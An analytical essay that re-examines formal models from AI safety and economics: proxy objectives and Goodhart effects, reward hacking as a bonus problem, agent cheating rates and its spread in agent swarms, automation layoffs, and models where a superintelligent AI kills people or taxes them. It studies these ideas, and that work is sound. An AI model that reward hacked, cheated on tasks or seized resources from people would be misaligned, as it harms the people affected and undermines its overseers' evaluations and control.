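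If the robot can also hold everything else fixed, the human can reach the best state by always naming the most and the least sensitive attributes. Starting from 1, 1, 7 and 7, the designers could first name ad revenue and well-being. The robot makes both 5, and utility rises from 16 to 18. They then name engagement and diversity, the robot makes those 5 as well, and utility reaches 20. Each proxy leaves out half of what the designers care about. This seems to be the most informative result in the paper, since someone who accepted Theorem 1 might well expect a series of incomplete goals to end as badly as a single one. Reviewer 1 restated every other result in a sentence but not this one, noting that it was more complicated.

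Reviewer 3 objected that the human needs to know the true utility function to find the most sensitive attributes, and that anyone who knew it could simply give it to the robot. This is a little too strong, because designers need only compare the attributes near the current state. A parent can likewise tell that a child needs sleep more than another story without a full account of what is good for the child. But Neth points out that different attributes matter in different states, so designers must be able to measure each of them at some point, and they adopted a proxy because they could not. The method helps designers who can judge each attribute but cannot list them all in advance. It does not help with an attribute that nobody can measure, as may be true of well-being, because nobody would notice when it became the most sensitive one.

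Holding everything else fixed can also be a bad idea. Reviewer 3 imagined a garden with a growing tree whose height is not in the proxy. To hold its height constant, the robot would have to keep cutting the tree.

Neth suggests the less demanding rule of letting the system run and stopping it when things get worse. On the website, this would keep most of the improvement from 16 to 20 if the designers noticed the decline soon after the peak. The rule does not guarantee any improvement, because utility may fall from the first step. It also assumes that the harm shows up quickly, that people can tell the system caused it, and that the system lets them switch it off.

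### When does maximising a proxy do harm?

Neth mainly objects that compactness is the wrong condition, both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the lower bounds can keep utility from falling even when the condition holds. For example, if happiness and beauty both start at 2, utility is 4, and a robot that maximises happiness alone raises it to 4.25. Compactness is too strong because it rules out any utility function that has a minimum. If we rescale utility so that every state scores between 0 and 1 and the ranking of states stays the same, neither people's preferences nor the robot's behaviour changes, but compactness fails and Theorem 2 no longer applies. Whether utility can become "arbitrarily low" therefore depends partly on the scale used to measure it.

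Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance requires that every best feasible state has at least one unmentioned attribute above its lower bound. If it holds, the robot does not reach a best feasible state (Theorem 1). Actual Balance, which is stronger, requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its lower bound today, and that every feasible state with this attribute at its bound is worse than today's state. If it holds, the robot leaves people worse off than if they had never switched it on.

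Informally, Actual Balance means that losing a certain thing would make the world worse whatever we got in return. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this condition and Theorem 1. The condition is useful because people can argue about it using real examples, such as whether any number of extra publications could make up for a university department that had stopped doing significant work.

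The condition is also stricter than necessary. In the website example, a state with no well-being can have a utility of up to 17.3 if the other three attributes share the budget equally, which is more than the starting utility of 16. The same is true of a state with no diversity, so Actual Balance fails. Yet the robot still does harm, because it drives both attributes to zero and ends at a utility of 14.1. It would be enough to require that every feasible state with all the unmentioned attributes at their bounds is worse than the starting state.

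All these results depend on the proxy leaving something out and on the robot being able to adjust each attribute separately. Suppose that community well-being is always half of engagement quality, because good conversations make people happier. A system that maximises revenue and engagement then also produces some well-being, and utility ends at about 16.4, slightly above where it started. Theorem 1 no longer holds, because well-being is not at its minimum.

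A goal that mentions every attribute can also be unsafe. If the designers listed all four attributes but gave revenue and engagement ten times the weight of the others, the system would end at about 15.5. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies of this kind, along with proxies that are correct about nearly every state. In one example, a railway junction has four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. An agent that agrees with people about the other three settings can still rate the crash highest, and a powerful enough agent will then bring it about. Restated, if a test allows an agent one mistake, that mistake can be the worst one possible. The result shows that such an agent could pass the test, but not how likely training is to produce one.

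Another approach treats the proxy as the true goal plus an error. If somebody picks the highest scorers from a large group, each was picked because of real quality or a lucky error. The effect of selecting harder depends on which of the two has the heavier tail, meaning which takes extreme values more often. As *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains, selecting harder stays useful when the goal has the heavier tail. As the error's tail gets heavier by comparison, selecting harder becomes useless and then harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this to errors that depend on the goal itself, and find that the dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. These conditions cannot be worked out just from the premise that proxies are imperfect.

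In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) limit the value of every outcome to between −1 and 1, so their results do not depend on unlimited losses. They define a catastrophe as an outcome much worse than what people have now. They prove that a safe goal for a very capable agent must contain at least D/p bits of information about what the designer wants. Here p is the highest chance that such an agent could bring about any particular outcome, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. With less information, the agent does worse than one that acts at random, though an agent with suitably limited abilities can still do some good.

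Marklund and colleagues' theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about any other. They relax this assumption by letting the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes. The bound depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the designer accepts a 50% chance of safety. In the simplest version of the model, the goal then needs about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues have much rarer safe outcomes in mind, and suggest the true figure could be millions or billions of terabytes.

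## Removing the AI terms to find a general theorem underneath

The second test is to rewrite a conclusion about AI in the terms of another industry. An AI lab becomes a factory, and a catastrophe becomes a spill into a river. A reward model, the part of a training system that scores an AI's output, becomes a bonus scheme.

If the proof still holds without the AI terms, the next step is to find the weakest assumptions that give the result. Modellers often assume more than they need because linear and smooth functions make the algebra easier. An objection that a relationship isn't really linear may therefore be correct without undermining the conclusion.

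### Whoever bears more of the harm

In the toy safety model, a lab that bore more of the harm chose more safety. This result does not depend on the model's assumptions that the harm prevented rises in a straight line and the cost follows a smooth curve. Suppose somebody who bears a share b of the harm chooses a safety level s, which prevents harm H(s) and costs C(s). More safety always prevents more harm, but the cost can have any shape, including jumps and flat stretches. This person wants to maximise bH(s) − C(s).

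Let one owner bear a share b and choose s, and let another bear a larger share b′ and choose s′. Each owner likes their own choice at least as much as the other's:

bH(s) − C(s) ≥ bH(s′) − C(s′)

b′H(s′) − C(s′) ≥ b′H(s) − C(s)

When we add the two lines, the costs cancel and leave

(b′ − b)(H(s′) − H(s)) ≥ 0.

Since b′ is larger than b, H(s′) must be at least as large as H(s), so s′ is at least as large as s. This completes the proof, which applies to paint factories and ferries as well as AI labs.

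The proof works because the payoff has increasing differences, which means the gain from moving to a higher choice grows with the parameter. Here the parameter is b, and the gain is b times the extra harm prevented, minus the extra cost.

A weaker property, single crossing, is enough. It requires only that if a step up is worthwhile at some b, it is also worthwhile at every higher b. Suppose moving from two units of safety to five is worth −3 to a lab that bears a fifth of the harm, 6 to one that bears half, and 4 to one that bears all of it. The gain shrinks between the second lab and the third, so differences are not increasing. But the gain changes sign only once, from negative to positive, and a lab's choice between the two levels depends only on that sign.

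In *Monotone Comparative Statics*, Milgrom and Shannon (1994) found a necessary and sufficient condition for the best choice to move in one direction as a parameter rises. When there is only one variable to choose, the condition is single crossing. It is necessary because, if a step up in safety were worthwhile when the lab's share of the harm, b, was low but not when it was higher, a lab with only those two safety levels to choose from would reduce its safety as b rose.

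In practice, a lab that tests its systems creates records that a court might use against it. If a new liability law makes the lab bear more of the harm and also makes each test legally riskier, the costs in the two lines no longer cancel, and the lab might test less.

### Which assumptions matter

Economists used to work out the direction of such changes mainly by taking derivatives, which requires smooth curves. *Comparing Equilibria* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1994) offered an approach that uses only some of the usual assumptions and helps modellers identify the "critical" ones, without which the conclusion no longer follows. The safety proof has three critical assumptions: more safety prevents more harm, b affects nothing except the share of harm, and each owner does what is best for themselves. The assumption that each unit of safety costs more than the last is not critical.

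The assumption that harm follows a straight line is not critical either. *Comparing Optima* (Milgrom, 1994) shows that when somebody weighs a benefit against a cost, many conclusions about the direction of an effect that hold for simple benefit functions also hold for complicated ones. For instance, if a conclusion about how much a cautious investor invests holds for every straight-line relation between investment and expected return, it also holds for every curved one. Roughly, this is because a choice comes down to comparing options two at a time, and a straight line can pass through any two points on a curve. The modeller does have to show that the conclusion holds for straight lines in general, not just for one convenient line.

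The analysis is harder when an owner makes several choices at once. Suppose a factory can fit a filter, which costs 4 and prevents harm worth 40, or redesign its process, which costs 30 and prevents 90. Doing both costs 34 and prevents 92. An owner who bears a fifth of the harm fits only the filter, for a net gain of 4. An owner who bears all of it redesigns the process, for a net gain of 60, and leaves out the filter because adding it would cost 4 and prevent only 2 more. The harm prevented rises from 40 to 90, as the proof requires, but a regulator who judged owners by whether they fitted filters would wrongly conclude that the second owner cared less about harm.

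To exclude such cases, Milgrom and Shannon's general theorem also requires a condition called quasisupermodularity. Roughly, doing more of one thing must never make a worthwhile increase in another no longer worthwhile. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, showed that a weaker condition is enough to compare just two cases, such as a monopolist and a planner, or one firm under two different laws. Neither problem has to be quasisupermodular if the modeller can construct an artificial third problem that is and that lies between them.

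A result that compares two cases is useful for AI, because a paper's main result is often a comparison between what labs do and what a planner would do. But it covers only those two cases, so a proof that five labs take more risk than a planner would does not prove that each new lab adds to the risk.

When several labs respond to one another, the question is about equilibria rather than one person's best choice. Milgrom and Roberts's approach also works when there are several equilibria. The review *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024) credits it with identifying the critical properties of payoffs and choices that deliver a result. The easiest games to analyse are those in which each player does more when the others do more. Suppose that each lab takes more care when its rivals do. If all of them then bear more of the harm, the safest and least safe equilibria each become at least as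 safe as before. The theorem does not rule out the labs moving from the safest equilibrium to the least safe one.

None of these results shows how large the effect is. Suppose a lab must spend 20 on a testing centre before it can do any safety work. It can then do up to ten units, each of which costs 1 and prevents harm worth 10. The lab does all ten units if it bears more than 30 percent of the harm and none if it bears less. The theorem therefore holds both for a law that raises the lab's share from 5 to 25 percent, which leads to no safety work, and for one that raises it from 25 to 35 percent, which leads to all ten units.

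### Reward hacking as a bonus problem

An AI agent reward hacks when it gets a high score by exploiting gaps in its evaluation instead of doing what its designers wanted. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) aim to show that this is unavoidable, and to do so from axioms that no alignment researcher could deny. They assume that an AI's work has many qualities, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the AI responds to the evaluation, and that it has limited effort to divide among the qualities. By their Proposition 1, the AI never puts more effort into an unevaluated quality than its designers would want, and usually puts in less, which makes its work less valuable than it could have been. They conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug".

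A factory foreman could take the AI's place in Wang and Huang's model. The foreman has 100 hours a month to divide between making parts and training apprentices, and the owner values the two equally but pays a bonus only for parts. Every step of the proof still holds, as Wang and Huang themselves point out. The direction of Proposition 1 is a textbook result. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure, and Wang and Huang call the part of their proposition about unevaluated qualities a specific instance of that result.

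An even more general argument gives the core of it. Let V be the value of the foreman's work to the owner and R the score that the bonus depends on. The owner's favourite plan is the one with the highest V. The foreman wants the highest

(1 − λ)V + λR,

where λ, which Wang and Huang call the alignment gap, is between 0 and 1. It measures how far the bonus drives the foreman's behaviour, as opposed to the owner's real aims. If the foreman departs from the owner's favourite plan, V cannot go up, so R must go up or at least stay the same. Somebody who cares partly about a score therefore ends up with a score at least as high, and a value no higher, than under the owner's plan. The argument does not need separate qualities, smooth curves or a fixed number of hours.

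To calculate the size of the loss, we need specific curves. Suppose that the value of each task is the square root of the hours spent on it, so that the first hours achieve the most, and that the bonus gives parts the same weight as the owner does. At a gap of 0.5, the foreman puts a weight of 1 on parts and 0.5 on training. With square roots, the foreman divides the hours in proportion to the squares of these weights, spending 80 hours on parts and 20 on training. The owner gets √80 + √20 = 13.4, which is 5.1 percent less than the 2√50 = 14.1 that an even split would give.

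At a gap of 0.1, the split is about 55 to 45 and the owner loses 0.14 percent. At 0.9, the split is 99 to 1 and the owner loses about 23 percent. As the gap approaches 1, the foreman stops training altogether, much like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, which gives up everything its goal leaves out. For small gaps, the loss is about λ²/8 of the total, so halving the gap cuts the loss to about a quarter. Nobody can correct this bug completely while some gap remains, but in this example they can make the loss as small as they like by narrowing the gap, so "uncorrectable" is an odd word for it.

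Even the claim that there must be some loss depends on the curves. Suppose that training is a fixed 50-hour course, which the foreman either runs or skips. To a foreman with a gap of 0.5, running the course is worth 7.07 + 0.5 × 7.07 = 10.6 and spending all 100 hours on parts is worth 10, so the foreman runs it and the owner loses nothing. The same is true at any gap below about 0.59. In Wang and Huang's model, even a tiny gap usually has some effect, because the agent can always move a little effort from one quality to another.

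Exceptions also occur with smooth curves. If an unevaluated quality is worth so little that the designers would want no effort spent on it, the agent spends none either, so the agent's choice matches theirs. Wang and Huang overlook this case in their proof that the two choices always differ, though they mention it elsewhere in the proof.

### What the factory version reveals

The factory version also shows that the axioms are not quite enough to prove Proposition 1. In the second axiom, the evaluation reduces N qualities to a smaller number K, and Wang and Huang place no restriction on how it does so. But an owner could pay the foreman a share of profit. Profit is a single number, so K is 1, and if it counts parts and training in the right proportions, the foreman will divide the hours correctly. The proposition follows only because Wang and Huang later assume that the evaluation gives some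 qualities no weight.

The paper discusses a similar objection, that one overall score could judge an AI's whole performance. It replies that a single score loses the most information and lets the agent improve in only one direction. However, one direction is enough if it is the right one. In practice, nobody knows how to build a score that weighs everything correctly, which is a good reason to expect reward hacking. But a critic could deny this fact about the difficulty of evaluation while accepting all the axioms.

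Wang and Huang's model also gives the factory owner no reason to offer a bonus. As the bonus for parts shrinks towards zero, the foreman's split approaches the one the owner wants, whatever the alignment gap. Without evaluation, their agent wants just what its designers want, so evaluation can only do harm. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the worker needs a bonus because effort is unpleasant and the worker would otherwise choose how much to do and on what. The employer decides how strong to make the bonus, and if important tasks are hard to measure, a weak bonus or a fixed salary may be best. Wang and Huang leave out this decision, which is perhaps the most useful part of the older theory for anyone who designs a reward.

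Wang and Huang say their own contribution is what follows Proposition 1, starting with an index that designers could compute before releasing an AI. For each quality, the index divides the weight the agent gives it by the weight the designers give it. For example, if human raters reward pleasing answers too much compared with accurate ones, the index is higher for pleasing users, and the model predicts sycophancy. The index is more specific to AI because designers can examine a reward model, while employers can rarely examine what drives a worker.

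One of the predictions is wrong, however. Wang and Huang claim that an evaluated quality gets too little effort when its index is below 1. Suppose the bonus gives parts half the owner's weight, and the gap is 0.5. The foreman's weights are then 0.75 on parts and 0.5 on training, so the index for parts is 0.75. But the foreman spends about 69 hours on parts and 31 on training, so parts get too many. This follows from Proposition 1, because training gets fewer than 50 hours and the foreman uses all 100. With a fixed number of hours, only the relative weights matter, so the designers should compare each index with the others instead of with 1.

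### Do more tools make it worse?

Wang and Huang's Proposition 2 is about agents that use tools such as search engines and code interpreters. In the proposition, the evaluation covers a smaller and smaller share of the qualities that matter as the number of tools grows, and the distortion then becomes worse.

The first step relies on a fifth axiom, about combinations of tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, which is whether the agent uses it properly. At least a fixed fraction α of all pairs of tools each add another, such as whether the agent correctly passes one tool's output to the other. T tools form T(T − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of qualities grows roughly with the square of T. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that, and checking each quality uses at least a fixed amount of the budget, coverage must fall towards zero.

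The same argument applies to a company whose departments must work together in pairs and whose auditors grow in number only as fast as the departments. It is little more than the observation that squares eventually outgrow anything that rises more slowly. The interest lies in the premises and in how many tools it takes for this to happen. Suppose that each tool has one quality of its own, a tenth of the pairs add one more each, and the designers can check five qualities per tool. With ten tools, there may be as few as 15 or so qualities, and the designers could check 50. With 100 tools, they could check 500 out of 595, and with 1,000 tools, 5,000 out of 50,950, or just under 10 percent.

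The fixed fraction is a stronger assumption than it looks. Wang and Huang defend it by saying that if tools never interacted, a system with several tools would be no better than a system with one. But each tool might work with five others, however many tools there are. Tools would then interact often, yet there would be at most 3.5 qualities per tool, so designers who could check five per tool could always check them all.

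The budget assumption is easier to defend. Adding a tool may take one short piece of code, but checking it against every existing tool takes more work as the number of tools grows. Wang and Huang argue that no company increases its evaluation spending in proportion to the square of the number of tools. They also assume that the cost of checking one quality never falls below a fixed minimum, which may not hold if AI systems make checking cheaper.

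The second step has a gap. Wang and Huang claim that with enough tools, the distortion exceeds that of any system with a given higher level of coverage. They cite Proposition 1 for this, but it compares the agent's choice with the designers' at only one level of coverage, so it doesn't show that distortion rises when coverage falls.

The square-root example shows why the gap matters. Suppose there are 100 equally valuable qualities and the alignment gap is 0.5. The first column of losses below is for an evaluation that gives each covered quality its true weight. The second is for an evaluation that splits a fixed total reward among the qualities it covers, so if it covers only one, that quality gets 100 times its true weight.

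| Qualities evaluated, out of 100 | Loss with true weights | Loss with a fixed total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| 33 | 5.7% | 18.6% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 44.5% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 80.3% |

With true weights, the loss is greatest when the evaluation covers about a third of the qualities, and falls almost to nothing as coverage shrinks further. Wang and Huang do not define distortion for a whole system, but the pattern is the same if we count misplaced effort instead of lost value. The agent misplaces about 30 units of effort out of 100 when the evaluation covers half the qualities, and about three when it covers one. A reward for one quality in a hundred is weak, so the agent mostly follows its own motives, which are perfect by assumption. The earlier oddity about the bonus has the same cause.

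With a fixed total reward, Wang and Huang's claim holds, and the loss is large. I suspect this is closer to what they have in mind, and it may well be closer to the truth. A company that trains a coding agent only on whether its code passes certain tests probably does not train it more gently because the tests cover so little. But then the conclusion that less coverage means more distortion comes from an assumption about how the reward scales, which is not among the axioms. They suggest a relevant experiment in which the same AI model is given more and more tools and the qualities that nobody evaluates are measured.

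### How often AI agents cheat

Real AI agents differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It includes the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 AI models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8 percent, according to *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (East Money). Google DeepMind's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs.

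These rates measure cheating, not the loss in Wang and Huang's model. In the model, a foreman who spends 55 hours on parts instead of 50 counts as distorted, but no one would call that cheating. The rates do show that a company choosing between agents learns little from the word "inevitable". The theorem assumes finite evaluation for all 20 AI models, so that assumption cannot explain why one cheats nearly 80 times as often as another. The explanation has to come from things the theorem leaves open, such as how strongly a model responds to its evaluation and what the evaluation rewards.

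The rate of cheating can also change when the evaluation does not. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. In one, agents worked on a new problem without seeing any teammates' work. Of those that had earlier seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

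Wang and Huang's model has only one agent, so that agent has no neighbours. They could describe Vaid's result as a rise in the alignment gap, because they define the gap by how an agent behaves, not as a fixed property of the system. But somebody would have to measure the gap again in each new setting before the model could predict anything about size.

### Layoffs and lost customers

A model of automation makes a useful second case, because its authors draw much more policy from it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, consider N identical firms that each decide what share of their tasks to hand over to AI. Each automated task saves the firm s in wages, but the next task is always harder to automate, at a rate k. The displaced workers have less to spend, which costs the firms ℓ in sales for each automated task. The firms share this loss equally, so the one that automates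 bears only ℓ/N. When none of the limits bind, each firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, while the share that would be best for all the firms together is (s − ℓ)/k. The excess is

ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k.

The same three formulas describe N factories around a lake if each ton of waste a factory dumps saves it s in disposal costs and does damage ℓ to water that all the factories use equally, and if each further ton is harder to dump at the same rate k. The factories therefore dump too much, even if they foresee the damage perfectly, and the excess grows with the number of factories. A single factory would dump the right amount, and so would many factories under a tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) per ton. These are the same as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's main claims about layoffs, and they hold for any harm that N firms share equally and that adds up in this way. The first claim holds more widely still,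 because the two-line proof shows that a firm that bears only part of the lost sales automates at least as much as one that bears all of them, whatever form the cost of automating takes.

The result that over-automation hurts the firms' owners as well as workers also holds without the AI terms. The factories pollute their own water, and the two boats on the fishing lake reduce their own catch.

Other claims depend on the particular story about customers, such as the claim that a universal basic income would not reduce the excess. People would receive the income whether or not a firm automated their jobs, so it would not change what one more automated task costs the firm. Payments that go only to displaced workers would make ℓ smaller, because they replace part of the lost wages. The lake version has no counterpart to this distinction, so a reader has to judge it by how well the model describes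 spending.

The claim that better AI makes the problem worse needs a further assumption. The saving s does not appear in the formula for the excess, so making AI cheaper leaves the excess unchanged as long as none of the limits bind. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas get their result from an extension in which AI also raises a firm's output. Each firm then tries to take customers from its rivals by automating more than they do, but none succeeds because they all do the same. This is a contest, and the argument would also work for machines of any kind.

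The size of the problem depends on how much of their income workers spend on their own sector's products. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustration, they spend half, AI does a task for 30 percent of the wage, and displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay. The lost sales then come to 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 of a wage per task, against a saving of 0.7, and firms with very many competitors automate twice as much as would be best for them collectively. A half may be reasonable if the sector represents most of the economy. If it is a single industry and its workers spend 2 percent of their income on its products, the lost sales are 0.014 of a wage and the firms automate only about 2 percent too much. The rest of the lost spending would then affect firms in other industries, which the model leaves out.

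## Finding the assumption that decides the answer

Suppose an AI far stronger than any government wants resources and cares nothing for people. In one economic model, the AI kills everyone and takes what they own, while in another it leaves them alive and takes a share of what they make. Both conclusions follow from their assumptions, so the results must differ because the assumptions do.

Replacing one assumption at a time is easier with a pair of opposing models. Each model's assumptions offer plausible alternatives to the other's, so a reader can list them side by side and swap them until the answer flips. Using a pair also gives some protection against modellers who choose assumptions to produce the result they want, a habit the finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer has criticised.

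### A market where one trader can kill the others

The alignment researcher who answered Cowen's challenge began with the textbook theory of exchange without production. Prices settle where the amount people want of each good equals the amount that exists. The researcher then made one consumer a superintelligent AI. Before trading starts, it can either leave the others alone and spend the value of its own goods, or kill them and spend the value of everybody's.

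Under the theorem, there is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everyone, and no other equilibrium is better for the AI. After killing everyone, the AI has all the goods in the world, and at some set of prices it would choose exactly that. It could not get more of any good by trading.

For example, suppose the AI owns six tons of iron and two of copper, and people own two of iron and six of copper. Each side's satisfaction is its iron multiplied by its copper. If they trade, both sides end up with four tons of each metal, and the AI's satisfaction rises from 12 to 16. If the AI kills everyone, it has eight tons of each metal and a satisfaction of 64.

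The researcher allowed for a tie between killing and trading when the AI would get everything it wants by trading. The model's assumptions exclude this case, because every consumer always wants more of every good and the other consumers start with some of each. Killing is therefore strictly better for the AI than trading.

The researcher admitted that simply adding this option felt close to cheating, but defended the model as a baseline. In most economic models, the only reason agents do not kill and rob one another is that the modeller has given them no way to do it. Anyone who rejects the conclusion should therefore be able to name the assumption they reject. They may think that AI will never be able to kill everyone, that designers will give it a goal that rules out killing, or that AI systems will not pursue a fixed goal at all, and different evidence bears on each of these claims.

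In plain words, the theorem is that someone who wants everything will take it if doing so requires no sacrifice and leads to no later loss. Most of the disagreement is about the assumption that there is no later loss.

### A ruler who collects every year

In 2025 Cowen shared a paper by the economist Henry Thompson with a more hopeful conclusion, in the Marginal Revolution post *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence*. Cowen added that the point was "to build out a literature", not to treat any one paper as conclusive.

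In Thompson's model, people produce zinc and the AI wants it. Thompson starts with a government that can punish theft. As long as punishing the AI costs people less than letting it steal, the threat of punishment is believable and the AI buys zinc instead of stealing it. Thompson then removes people's protections one after another.

Thompson first makes the AI too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs rule elsewhere and people can move. If the local AI takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival that takes less. If it takes only part of the zinc, they stay. Thompson then removes the rivals. A single AI that rules everyone has a lasting stake in what people make, because if it takes all the zinc this year, they have less reason to make any next year. It may therefore do better by taxing them. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who applied it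 to human autocrats.

The same condition decides both cases. Let S be what the AI gets in a year when it takes everything, s the smaller amount it can take in each later year, and T the amount it gets every year if it only skims or taxes. If a gain next year is worth δ times the same gain today, the AI holds back when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S = 10, T = 5 and s = 1, the AI holds back if it values next year's zinc at least 56 percent as much as this year's. If discouraged people kept working hard enough for the AI to take 4 a year, that threshold would rise to 83 percent, so in this model people are safer when their output falls further after a robbery.

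In Thompson's last case, the AI gets only one chance to take anything. People respond by making just enough zinc for themselves, and they make more only if the AI pays in advance, which it does if it is patient enough.

The conclusion in this case depends on a change of assumption that is easy to miss. In the earlier cases, Thompson assumes that the AI gains more by robbing discouraged people than by buying from them. Here it gains less by robbing them than by buying from them or even ignoring them. Under the earlier assumption, it would take the little they had and offer no credit. The change is reasonable, since people who produce only for themselves have less to steal.

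Thompson defends the models by arguing that they start from some of the AI safety field's most pessimistic assumptions and still do not end in total confiscation, which requires enforcement, escape and patience all to fail at once. This conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people, and argues that a patient owner would feed, heal and educate its slaves as long as this raised what it could extract from them.

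### Swapping the assumptions

The model with killing and Thompson's case of a single ruler compare as follows:

| Assumption | Model with killing | Thompson's single ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Does the AI care about people? | No | No |
| Can people resist or escape? | No | No |
| What is there to take? | A fixed stock of goods | New output every year |
| How long does it last? | One round | Without end |
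| Does taking everything cost the AI anything? | No | Yes, later output falls |
| Can the AI produce anything with what it takes? | No | No |

Suppose seizing everything people own would give the AI 100 today. If it leaves people alive, they produce 10 a year as long as it takes no more than half. If the model covers only one year, the AI gets 100 by seizing everything and at most 5 by leaving people alive, so it seizes everything.

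Now suppose the model has no final year. An income of 5 a year is then worth 5 divided by the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the AI marks down future gains. At 4 percent the income is worth 125, more than the 100 the AI could seize, so the AI holds back. At 6 percent it is worth about 83, so the AI seizes the 100. Adding future output is enough to change the first model's answer to Thompson's if the discount rate is below 5 percent.

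Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because software has no natural lifespan. But an AI may expect its developers or a rival to replace it. If it discounts the future at 4 percent and also faces a 10 percent chance of replacement each year, it behaves roughly as if its discount rate were 14 percent. The income from people is then worth only about 36.

Comparing two models this way can miss an assumption they share. In both of these, the AI produces nothing with what it takes. Suppose instead that it could use people's land, mines and power stations to make 12 a year by itself. At a discount rate of 4 percent, seizing them is worth 12/0.04 = 300, against 125 from taxing people 5 a year. At 6 percent the figures are 200 and 83. People are no longer safer with a more patient AI, because patience raises the value of the AI's own output in the same proportion as the value of the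 tax. If conquest is free, the AI seizes everything at any discount rate as long as it can make more than 5 a year alone.

If conquest is expensive enough, greater patience can make an AI more likely to attack. Suppose conquest costs the AI 150. At 4 percent, conquest is worth 300 − 150 = 150, which still beats the 125 from holding back. At 6 percent, it is worth only 50, which is less than the 83 from holding back. So the more patient AI attacks and the less patient one doesn't, the reverse of what happened when the AI could not produce. Thompson warns that training AI systems to care only about the near future may backfire because they would grab more. That advice is sound for an AI that depends on what people make, but it could be wrong for one that doesn't.

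A common reply is that even an AI that is better than people at everything would gain by leaving some work to them. It could let them make zinc while it worked on harder problems. Thompson makes this argument, and a reader of the model with killing suggested adding it. The argument is right about people's labour, but people also use land, energy and materials that the AI could use for other things. It has a reason to spare them only if their work is worth more to it than those other uses. Their work is worth more while the AI needs them to run the mines, but may not be once it has robots that run the mines just as well. An AI that holds back one year may therefore have a reason to attack a few years later.

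The cost of conquest includes damage and the risk of failure. In the example without the cost of 150, a war that destroyed 60 percent of the mines and power stations would leave the AI able to make 4.8 a year. At 4 percent, that is worth 120, slightly less than the 125 it could get by taxing people. Rivals may also raise the cost, but only if they compete. The researcher who wrote the model with killing expects AIs that each want to kill people to cooperate and divide what they take, in which case moving from one AI to another would not help people.

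The answer depends on whether people make something that the AI could not replace even if it had the resources they use, and on how many resources the AI would use up in conquering them, so neither verdict holds in general. Arguing for either model requires evidence about those facts, which neither proof provides.

### When buyers cannot see the code

A market can fail people even if no AI conquers anyone. The first welfare theorem states that, under certain conditions, competitive markets produce efficient outcomes, in which nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Such outcomes need not be fair or pleasant. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) examines whether the theorem still holds when machines make other machines and buyers may not know what software the machines run.

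In the model, firms own the machines and decide how much electricity to give them. Each machine lasts for one round of production. Its software contains a number h, and the machine first makes h copies of itself, including the software, then uses its remaining capacity to make goods that people want. An efficient machine has h = 1, so it replaces itself and uses the rest of its capacity for people. A small copying error might produce a machine with h = 1.01.

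If buyers can read the machines' software, each type of machine has its own price, and the theorem holds. Machines that make too many copies of themselves can sell for nothing, so firms have no reason to give them the electricity to multiply. The efficient outcome can then survive small copying errors. If buyers cannot tell machines apart at all, every machine gets the same electricity, and those that make too many copies multiply. The only stable outcome is then one in which machines produce only more machines, leaving people nothing to consume.

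In the case in between, buyers see how many copies a machine made, plus a random error. Ely and Szentes prove the surprising result that zero consumption is again the only stable outcome, however small the errors are.

For example, suppose the errors are never larger than 0.1 and their likelihood falls in a straight line to zero at that size. A normal machine makes one copy, so its reading is never above 1.1. A greedy machine that makes 1.01 copies is detected only if its reading is above 1.1, which happens 0.5 percent of the time. Even if firms destroy every copy made by a detected machine, the greedy machines multiply by at least 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, each round. After 1,000 rounds there are about 140 times as many. Halving a machine's greed halves its gain but cuts its chance of detection by three quarters, so some small amount of greed always leaves more surviving copies, on average,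 than a normal machine makes.

Suppose instead that every error up to 0.1 is equally likely. The same machine is then detected 5 percent of the time. If firms destroy the copies, the number of its descendants falls by about 4 percent a round, and greedier machines decline even faster. The efficient outcome can therefore survive, even though the readings are less accurate on average. The proof rules this case out by assuming that the likelihood of an error falls smoothly to zero. The result therefore requires not only imperfect transparency but also that very small departures from good behaviour are almost impossible to notice.

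That may well be true of software, since many kinds of measurement error tail off gradually. A more doubtful assumption is that buyers are certain all machines are normal, and so ignore any reading that a normal machine could have produced. Buyers who knew about copying errors might start to pay less for suspicious machines once greedy ones became common.

### Whether to wait for knowledge or use the technology to get it

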